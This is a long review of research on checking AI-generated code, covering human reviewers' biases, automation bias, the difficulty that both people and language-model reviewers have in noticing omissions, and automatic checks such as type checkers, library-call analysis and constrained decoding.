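There is better evidence that reviewers' judgements depend on things other than the code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, randomly varying whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author appeared to have used AI. Engineers rated identical code lower in quality, readability and security when they believed a junior developer had written it. The author's apparent seniority did not affect how many comments they left.

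Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on those, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. They did not report how many bugs the engineers found.

Seniority is a different cue from tidiness, so this result supports the first claim only by analogy. A direct test would show reviewers the same fault in tidy and untidy versions of the code. In the closest experiment, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision and varied how complex the code was. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complex code usually looks less tidy, so a pleasing appearance probably doesn't explain this result. The developers may instead have given the benefit of the doubt to code they could not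 fully follow.

### Relying on an automated aid

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. Spinellis expects it to affect code review, where reviewers may accept faulty code written by a model, such as a duplicated routine, and may fail to notice something the model left out, such as an error handler.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick. They also watched a map and gauges for 100 events, each requiring them to press a button. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes was not.

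The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although the map or gauges contradicted them.

Professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

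On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they relied on it. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task. Knowing that models make mistakes may therefore not be enough to make a reviewer check a model's work.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly and lowered that rate by about 52 points on the 12 it got wrong. At these rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about 20% of events. Automation bias is therefore not in itself a reason to work without automation, but it changes which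 errors people make.

Spinellis ends his essay by urging reviewers to be even more vigilant. A second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, suggests that such advice has little effect. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced their errors. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Students who learned about the two typical errors in advance followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

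The comparison with code review is loose. The students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while also doing another task, and the correct answer was on the screen. A code reviewer has more time but often has nothing as reliable as the gauges to check the code against.

### When reviewers know that a model wrote the code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether labelling code as AI-generated makes reviewers more careful. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but some sections carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with a made-up prompt. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same lines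 with and without it.

Participants spent more time looking at code with the label, especially when it was complex. The increase was about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line section, about five seconds (33%) for a six-line section, and negligible for very short sections.

The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took longer but were no more thorough. But jump length may not capture all careful reading, since a reviewer who reads a difficult line three times takes longer and may understand it better, even if the length of each jump stays the same.

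The files contained planted faults, but the researchers told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not measure how many faults each participant found. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra time helped.

Because all the code was written by humans, any difference in reviewers' behaviour must come from the label. But the experiment cannot show how people review real model code, which may contain different faults, more comments or unrequested features. If faults in model code are harder to spot, reviewers could spend 60% more time on it and still find fewer of them. The experiment also cannot show what happens when reviewers don't know that a model wrote the code.

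In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants, mostly students, checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot in three small Java projects. The researchers chose prompts that led Copilot to make particular mistakes. The code had 12 listed bugs, two of which were missing cases. The half of the participants who knew that Copilot had written the code did better than the other half and searched more, but reported a higher mental workload.

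Participants who had not been told that a model wrote the code often failed to recognise it. In interviews, participants described generated code as stronger in syntax and weaker in logic, which fits the claim that its appearance is a poor guide to its correctness. However, the experiment included no human-written code for comparison, so it does not show that faults are harder to find in generated code. Participants also had instructions to check and repair the code, which probably made them more alert than a reviewer who expects a change to work.

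Many reviewers say they are already more cautious with generated code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 65% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human one. Reviewers' behaviour can differ from their survey answers, however. Many of Khojah's participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they took longer.

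In controlled experiments, an AI label often has little effect on what reviewers decide. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect on whether developers accepted a revision. The engineers in the Microsoft experiment, 98% of whom used AI to write code themselves, rated code about equally whether or not the author had used AI. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI rated authors who used it as less competent. Reviewers' extra caution may therefore fade as AI use becomes normal. The Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure, which appeared in a short message beside the code.

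### Is missing code harder to notice?

Reviewers may miss omissions because a pull request shows added and removed lines, and the refund limit missing from version C is not on any of them. To notice it, a reviewer has to know what the function should do and check whether each part is there.

Most reviewers do not seem to use the prompt as a requirement to check the code against. In the eye-tracking experiment, the label showed participants the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, but only seven of the 32 reported using it this way. Others used it as documentation of what the code did, which is less likely to reveal omissions.

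Reviewers also tend to focus on whatever they see first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. These reviews changed what the experts focused on and helped them find more minor problems, but no more of the serious ones.

Medical studies offer a more direct comparison because doctors now check drafts written by AI, but the evidence is divided. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), however, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each (cited in Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*).

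Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the drafts (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes the same design). According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to recognise emergencies: a possible blood clot and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy.

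This result counts against the idea that people always overlook omissions more than other errors, but the experiment was small. Twenty physicians each reviewed two drafts with each kind of error, giving only 40 judgements per kind, so a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The physicians also did similarly poorly on both kinds, which supports the broader worry about fluent drafts. Skitka's study likewise gives no sign that omissions are the greater danger, since the students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events.

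How far the medical result applies to code probably depends on what the reviewer can compare the code with. The physicians read a short message and a short reply, and they knew from their training which symptoms were urgent. Reviewing the refund function for a missing limit is similar, because a competent developer would expect a limit there.

Other omissions are harder to spot because the requirement may appear only in a long document that the reviewer has not read, or the missing check may belong in a file that the pull request doesn't touch. For example, a reviewer who sees only the refund function cannot tell that the administrator's screen bypasses the refund limit. Reviewers also have no equivalent of medical training to teach them a shop's own rules, such as whether clerks may issue partial refunds.

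### More changes to review

Reviewers appear to have more code to read. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*). Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Forty-five percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

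Increases in the number and size of pull requests multiply. If a team receives 25% more pull requests and each is 20% longer, it has 50% more code to review. Even if it spends 20% more time on reviews, the time per line falls by a fifth.

Although 82% of the respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests.

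CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a product that it says relieves this bottleneck. The survey also recorded only impressions and didn't test whether confident reviewers found more errors. The 74% who were not very confident may include many who were fairly confident.

It is less clear that reviewers spend less time on each change. In the same survey, 38% said review had become slower since they adopted AI, and 25% said faster. Reviews may be slower because reviewers read more carefully or just because changes wait longer in the queue. Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier, but total review time could rise even if reviewers spend less time on each change.

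Records from public GitHub projects give mixed evidence on whether human review is becoming less thorough. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that teams merge pull requests written by AI agents several times faster than human ones and discuss them less, even per changed line. But the share of agent-written pull requests merged with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. In contrast, a study that followed individual reviewers found that they approved more and commented less over time.

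Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count reviews. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had asked the agent for the code reviewed it, while 21.5% of human-written ones were reviewed only by the developer who wrote them. Agents' pull requests receive independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who asked for the code counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author.

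None of these records show how many faults the reviewers missed. Few companies could supply that figure, since only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users.

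## Why AI reviewers miss what is absent

A team with more pull requests than its developers can read may ask a language model to review them. An AI reviewer can read every changed line and the whole request, so lack of time limits it less than it limits human reviewers. But omissions are just as hard for it to catch, because it has to think of a missing line before it can flag that the line is missing.

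### The argument from absence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty for answer keys in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, and their argument also applies to code. Let S\* be the set of things a program must do and S the set of things it does. Anything in S but not in S\* is surplus or wrong, and anything in S\* but not in S is an omission.

For the refund function, S\* consists of sending the money, recording the refund and enforcing the limit on total refunds. Version C does only the first two, so the limit is an omission. If Version C also retries unanswered payments, which nobody requested, the retry is surplus.

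Now suppose the reviewer can ask an infallible expert whether any given behaviour belongs in S\*. The reviewer asks about the three things the function does and learns that the retry doesn't belong. But the answers would be the same for a shop with no refund limit, such as one that sometimes refunds more than the price as a goodwill gesture. Until the reviewer asks about a limit, it cannot tell the two shops apart, so it cannot confirm that the function is complete.

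This shows that a reviewer cannot rule out omissions by examining only what is there. Reviewers can still notice some omissions. A competent reviewer may well think of a refund limit unprompted, and one who knows that the request had three requirements can tell that one is missing, though not which one. If the request states every requirement, as it does for version C, the reviewer can compare the code with the request.

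### Comparing two versions of a document

Models often failed to find missing text even when they were given the complete version. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked which ones were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests from large GitHub projects. A simple program can solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

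On pull requests, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 40.0%. F1 combines recall, the share of the missing lines that the model names, with precision, the share of the lines it names that really are missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a pull request has 100 changed lines and a copy of it lacks ten of them. A model that names four of the missing lines, plus six that are still there, scores 40% on precision, recall and F1. If recall were the only measure, a model could get a perfect score by repeating all 100 lines. Its precision would be only 10%, however, so its F1 would be 18%.

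Fu and colleagues also ran the opposite test on three of the models, inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines. All three scored at least 86.2% at finding the insertions in pull requests, compared with 29.0% to 35.7% for deletions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since text about Harry Potter stands out in a pull request even to a reader who never looks at the original. Inserting plausible code would have been a fairer test.

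The proposed explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that transformers (the design behind most language models) use to draw on earlier text. For each new token, the model compares a query with the key of every token it has read, and takes most of its information from the closest matches. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no keys for a query to match.

To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with the placeholder "missing line". Claude's F1 on pull requests, without extended reasoning, rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 31.3% to 46.8% and Llama 4 Maverick from 29.0% to 46.8%. The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because placeholders also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help a human reader too.

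These scores are out of date, and a coding agent can run a comparison program instead of relying on its own reading. The task also differs from ordinary review, where nobody has a complete version of the code. Still, the experiment shows that a model could miss an omission even when the prompt contained all the information needed to find it.

### Reviewing without a complete version

Chen and colleagues tested reviewers that had no complete version to consult. The reviewers checked answer keys, each listing the words that can express a given meaning. Each of the 240 keys came in three forms: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. The reviewer had to say which words to remove and which to add.

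| Reviewer | Added words caught | Missing words recovered | Additions suggested per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught added words six to seven times as often as they recovered missing ones. The largest model narrowed the gap mainly by suggesting many more words, including about five times as many for keys that were already correct.

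Raw detection rates can mislead because they ignore false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught 86% of the added words and recovered 57% of the missing ones, but it also suggested removals for 65% of the correct keys and additions for 84%. Subtracting these false alarm rates gives a net score of +20 points for added words and −27 for missing ones.

The gap also appeared when the answer was easy to check. In a second test, GPT-5.1 received a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could find every omission by checking each word against the rule. Its net scores were +30 points for added words and +9 for missing ones, though the 95% interval for the missing-word score includes zero.

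The subtraction is a crude correction because it compares how often a reviewer restores the particular missing words with how often it adds anything to a correct key. A reviewer that found every missing word but always suggested an extra one would score zero. The experiment also used word lists, not code. Reasoning may help a great deal. When GPT-5.1 wrote such lists itself, its F1 rose from 67% to 98% once it could reason before answering.

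Reviewing clinical notes is closer to code review, because the reviewer compares a long text with a separate record of what it should contain. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a checked note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact established in the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered. The reviewing model also received the transcript of the consultation.

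Eight versions of the reviewer used the same model with different instructions, answer formats and numbers of votes. They scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from another model family, showed the same pattern, but the physicians in the earlier experiment caught both kinds of error about equally often.

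In practice a reviewer sees one note, not a pair. When the model was asked to check for completeness as well as accuracy, the share of incomplete notes it flagged rose from 10% to 40%, but the share of correct notes it flagged also rose, from 9% to 32%, so the instruction mostly made the model more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing.

### Listing the requirements first

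Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific things to check. In one method, a model listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removed unsupported or duplicate facts and graded the rest by severity. A model then checked whether each remaining fact was in the note, and the method flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones.

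A single prompt that told the model to make the list and then check it worked better when the model was allowed to reason, but it still caught only 36.9% of the incomplete notes, with 6.2% false alarms.

The list accounted for only part of the benefit. On a smaller set of notes, giving the reviewer the list but still asking for one overall score raised its success at ranking the pairs from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

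An overall score also hides omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts and flagged notes below a threshold, they caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes. When they instead flagged any note with a critical fact judged absent, they caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate.

Neither method worked well when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 7% of those omissions, and the rule about critical facts caught none. An AI reviewer might similarly overlook a missing check in code if a comment reads "never refund more than the customer paid" but no line enforces it.

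For version C, a reviewer using this approach should list the requirements from the request, including the limit on total refunds, before reading the function, since a list based on the code could repeat its omissions. The reviewer would then look for the code that enforces each requirement. This should help in code review for the same reason as in clinical notes, but the experiment did not test it on code.

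### Reviewers that reject correct code

In studies of code review, however, AI reviewers recognise missing logic fairly well and often object to correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of each task with either a correct program or a faulty one. When a model rightly rejected a faulty program, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known defect. Contrary to what the argument from absence might suggest, explanations matched most often when the defect was missing logic, at 81%. When the defect was surplus logic, 55% of the explanations described the wrong kind of defect.

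The 81% covers only faulty programs that the reviewer had already rejected, so it doesn't show how often reviewers detect missing logic. Reviewers may also use "missing logic" as a general complaint. One faulty program counted the digits of a number in a loop that stopped at 12 instead of 0. The defect was a wrong value, but the reviewer described it as missing digit-counting logic. A reviewer that describes most defects this way will often be right when something really is missing.

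The models in the study mainly erred by rejecting correct programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and supply a fix. The added requirements also reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from four to none. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections of correct solutions rose from 26% to 36%.

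Nearly half of the 4,190 wrong rejections with explanations were based on a broad claim that the logic was wrong or lacked steps, often without an example to prove it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Chen and colleagues also found invented requirements in tests written by models.

Running the code can overturn many of these rejections. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on the same tests, and reversed the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. The five models' average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, but four of the models accepted slightly more faulty programs. The method also relied on the benchmark's own tests, and a team that already has good tests has less need for the reviewer's verdict.

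Newer models also reject correct code, though the best ones rarely do. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 specifications had a correct module and a faulty one, and the models reviewed one module at a time. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules.

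Even a moderate rate of wrong rejections can make a reviewer's warnings hard to use. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each accepted 3.5% of the faulty modules, but GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct ones, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. If a tenth of all modules were faulty, only about 27% of GPT-5.4's rejections would be justified, compared with about 86% of Haiku's.

Some of the wrong rejections occurred because the models committed to a verdict too early. In three weaker models, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by eight percentage points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step, but still asking for the verdict first, lowered accuracy by one point. Jin and Chen's prompts also asked for the verdict first, which may be one reason their requests for explanations didn't help.

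### Why the results differ

The code tasks were probably easier for a reviewer than the clinical notes. Jin and Chen's reviewers compared a short description with one function, and Mahmud's compared a specification with one module. The clinical reviewers had to track dozens of facts from a conversation. When there are only a few requirements, a model can check all of them without explicitly listing them.

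Missing code also affects what a program does. A reviewer can work through two refunds on the same order and see that version C pays out too much, even without looking for a missing limit. A missing allergy in a clinical note leaves the other sentences unchanged, so the reviewer has no such clue. Finding missing code this way depends on trying the right input, though, and is harder when the relevant code is spread across many files.

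The code studies also use different scoring, giving a reviewer credit for rejecting a faulty program even if its reason is wrong. A model that rejected everything would therefore be credited with catching every omission. In Mahmud's study, however, 94% of the correct rejections identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception: it flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. Mahmud doesn't report omissions separately from other defects, so the low rate of missed bugs doesn't show that current models are good at finding missing code.

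The same reviewer can overlook real omissions and invent others, as GPT-5.1 did with the answer keys. In both cases, the reviewer's estimate of S\* is poor, and telling it to look harder for missing items may make it report more invented omissions as well as more real ones. Jin and Chen suggest making reviewers cite the requirement that the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. This should reduce invented objections, but they did not test it.

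### Does a second model have the same blind spots?

An AI reviewer can check code only against requirements that it learned in training or can find in the material it has. If the model that wrote the code never learned a rule, a reviewer with similar training may not have learned it either. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of the faults will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults.

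Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Each reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, Claude found all the textbook errors, such as an incorrect leap-year rule, in every run.

The five bugs in the second experiment broke conventions of particular professions. Claude found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that differed from market practice. In all five runs it raised a different concern about that function and declared the code correct. An earlier version of the experiment included the conventions in the functions' descriptions, but Zietsman removed them because the reviewer could just compare the code with the text.

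The third experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini found this error, in all five runs. Claude's review described the swapped times as the official ones. None of the four reviewers found a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a main diagnosis.

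These experiments show that models from different companies can miss the same error, and that using a different model sometimes helps. They don't show that a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes, because the bugs were planted and the experiments didn't compare a model's reviews of its own code with its reviews of another model's. Claude's false claim about the fuel times suggests that it could have made the same error when writing the code. The experiments used only a few functions, all chosen to test the idea, so they don't show how common shared blind spots are.

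In Mahmud's data, asking the same model repeatedly and taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. Three models each reviewed the hardware modules five times, and each model's five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. A vote among three models from different providers reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

Adding more AI reviewers is even less likely to help catch omissions of a company's private rules. If the shop requires a manager to approve refunds above 500 euros, but neither the request nor the project's files mention this, the reviewers have no basis for objecting when the refund function leaves out the approval.

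## Automatic checks on the code that is there

A program can look up whether a function exists, but it can't check code against a company's private rules if nobody has written them down. Teams usually run the quickest checks first. They resolve the imports, compile the code, check its types, run a static analyser (a program that looks for likely faults without running the code) and finally execute it.

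The four versions of the refund function show what each check can catch. Version A calls the invented function `payments.get_refund_status()` when the payment service doesn't respond. Version B retries payments that get no response, version C has no limit on total refunds, and version D discards payment errors.

| Check | A: invented function | B: unsafe retry | C: no limit | D: discarded error |
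|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and approved list | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compilation | Fails in Java or Rust, passes in Python | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Type checking | Fails if the library's signatures are available | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Static analysis | Fails with some tools | Fails only with a custom rule | Passes | Fails with a common rule |
| Execution | Fails if the service doesn't answer | Fails if the service pays but answers late | Fails if two refunds exceed the price | Fails if the service rejects the payment |

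### From the import line to a test run

The import check collects the names imported in the code, sets aside built-in modules and the project's own files, translates the rest into package names, which can differ from import names, and looks them up. A registry lookup rejects a package that nobody has published but accepts one published by an attacker. An approved list rejects both because it holds only packages that someone on the team has examined, but developers have to wait whenever they need a new package. The check has to run before installation, because installing a package can run its code. Version A passes this check because the payment library is real and only the function is invented.

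A Java or Rust compiler would reject version A's invented call. Python checks little more than syntax when it compiles code, so catching the call at that stage requires a type checker such as mypy or Pyright. The type checker infers what kind of value each expression holds and reports calls that don't match the library's signatures, which list each function's name, parameters and types. Versions B, C and D call real functions with the right kinds of values, so a type checker reports no errors in them.

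Many static analysers have a rule against catching every exception and doing nothing, which would flag version D. The rule can't distinguish a lost payment from an unsent thank-you email, so a developer still has to judge each warning. A team could also write its own rule that every payment request must carry an identifier. That rule would catch version B, but only if somebody thought to write it.

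Running the code can expose all four faults, but running it on one ordinary refund of 20 euros exposes none of them. One fault can also hide another. If version A's invented call were inside version D's `try` block, Python would raise an error about the missing function and the next line would discard the error. A type checker would still report the call.

The programming language also affects which errors show up when code is run. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified runtime errors in code generated in four languages. Numeric overflow, a result too large for its type, accounted for 44% of the errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust's debug mode stops the program when this happens, while in the other three languages the program usually continues with a wrong number.

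### How much type checkers find

Type checkers find many invented library features, but far from all. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran mypy and Pyright on Python code from six models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 to a model with two billion parameters. Depending on the model, Pyright flagged 55% to 70% of the programs that contained errors on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, and 16% to 41% on BigCodeBench, which draws on 139 libraries. False alarms were also common, and about two thirds of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained no error.

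A warning about a faulty program may also point to the wrong problem. Miranda-Pena and colleagues manually examined 200 cases of apparently invented features from each of three benchmarks. On DS-1000, mypy or Pyright flagged 57% of the cases but identified the actual problem in only 38%. On the other two benchmarks, they identified it in 4% and 10%. The researchers judged that better static tools could catch between 48.5% and 77%, depending on the benchmark. Some of the remaining cases are due to the benchmarks rather than the models, since about a third of the cases on two of the benchmarks came from unclear tasks.

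In one example, a model wrote code to pick at random from a list of pairs using a function from NumPy, a numerical library, but the function accepts only a one-dimensional list. The type information in the function's signature doesn't record the number of dimensions, so neither tool reported an error.

### Comparing calls with the library itself

A checker can also get its facts from the installed library. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, describe a method that works in four steps:

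1. It parses the generated code into a syntax tree, a structured map of the program, and extracts the imports, their abbreviations, the function calls and some of the arguments.
2. It imports each library and lists the public functions it finds there.
3. It looks up every call in that list. It also flags calls that lack their library's prefix, and a few mismatches, such as opening a `.csv` file with a function for Excel files.
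4. It edits the tree and turns it back into code. It replaces an unknown function with the real one whose spelling is closest, and adds missing imports.

The method never runs the generated code, but importing a library runs the library's own code, so the approved-list check has to come first. Khati and colleagues tested the method on 200 Python snippets from GPT-5, which they curated by hand. The snippets used five popular libraries, and 161 of the 200 contained an error.

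| Type of error | Snippets | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Wrong function name | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Function that doesn't fit the context | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All errors | 161 | 87.6% | 77.0% |

There were no false alarms on the 39 correct snippets, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

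The repair rate probably overstates how well the method would work on the names models ordinarily invent. Many of the wrong names were close misspellings, such as `pd.read_exel` for `pd.read_excel`, where the nearest real name is usually the intended one. A plausible invention such as `get_refund_status` may not resemble any real name. The method can also repair a misspelling wrongly. It changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a snippet that needed `np.mean`, so code that would have crashed now runs and does the wrong thing.

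Khati and colleagues present invented parameters as a central problem, but their list of library facts contains function names, not parameters, and none of the three error types in the test is an invented parameter. A checker that also recorded each function's parameters could catch many invented parameters, but not in calls to functions written to accept any named argument.

### Blocking errors during generation

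Constrained decoding checks code while the model is writing it. Each time the model proposes a token, a checker tests whether the text so far, including that token, could still become a valid program. If it couldn't, the software discards the token and tries another.

A checker that uses only the language's grammar prevents errors such as unmatched brackets, but not invented parameters. Python's grammar allows any name before the equals sign in a function call, so the line `payments.send_refund(order.id, amount, prevent_duplicates=True)` is grammatical whether or not `send_refund` has a `prevent_duplicates` parameter. The checker needs the function's signature to block the line when the parameter doesn't exist.

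Grammar errors are also a small part of the problem. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 6% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, are grammar errors and the other 94% are type errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether type constraints produce more correct programs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced a checker for TypeScript's types and reported that it more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased correctness. Biagiola and colleagues retested the approach with six models, running each setting ten times, and found that unconstrained generation solved more problems in almost every setting. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature (the least random setting), Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of problems without constraints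 and 72.3% with them.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to a checker that rejected valid code because it did not support some ordinary TypeScript features, including imports and calls to functions defined later in the file. When the checker blocked such a call, the model had to continue with a less probable token, and sometimes kept generating until it reached the time or length limit. But only 3.5% of Qwen's outputs hit a limit, so those cases explain at most about a third of its ten-point gap.

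A separate experiment with grammar checks varied how much of the language the checker accepted. A complete checker improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a two-billion-parameter one. Incomplete checkers reduced it by up to 97%. Before using constrained decoding, a team should therefore run the checker on its existing code, since any working file the checker rejects contains valid code that the checker doesn't cover.

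Blocking invalid names doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right ones, either. Miranda-Pena and colleagues constrained three small models with rules built from library documentation. Asked for a horizontal stem plot, the unconstrained model used a parameter, `use_line_collection`, that the plotting function did not accept. The constrained model used only valid parameters, but its plot still wasn't horizontal. On one benchmark, the constraint reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's programs with invented features from 6.0% to 4.4%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%.

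### Sending errors back to the model

When a check fails, a developer or agent usually gives the model the error message and asks for a new version. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, this usually removed a compilation error but rarely produced a correct program. They examined 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust for programming-contest problems. For part of this collection, the models had received feedback and up to two further attempts. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the seven models, classified the errors and agreed with human labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

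| Compilation error | Error remained | Error gone, but tests failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or method that doesn't exist | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

When the missing-import error disappeared, the program still failed its tests in about 85% of cases (68.0 out of 80.4). For undeclared variables, the figure was 93%. An agent that stops as soon as the error message is gone would therefore usually leave a wrong program. Runtime errors were even harder to fix. Depending on the class of error, 63% to 75% of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback, and only 4% to 10% passed all their tests.

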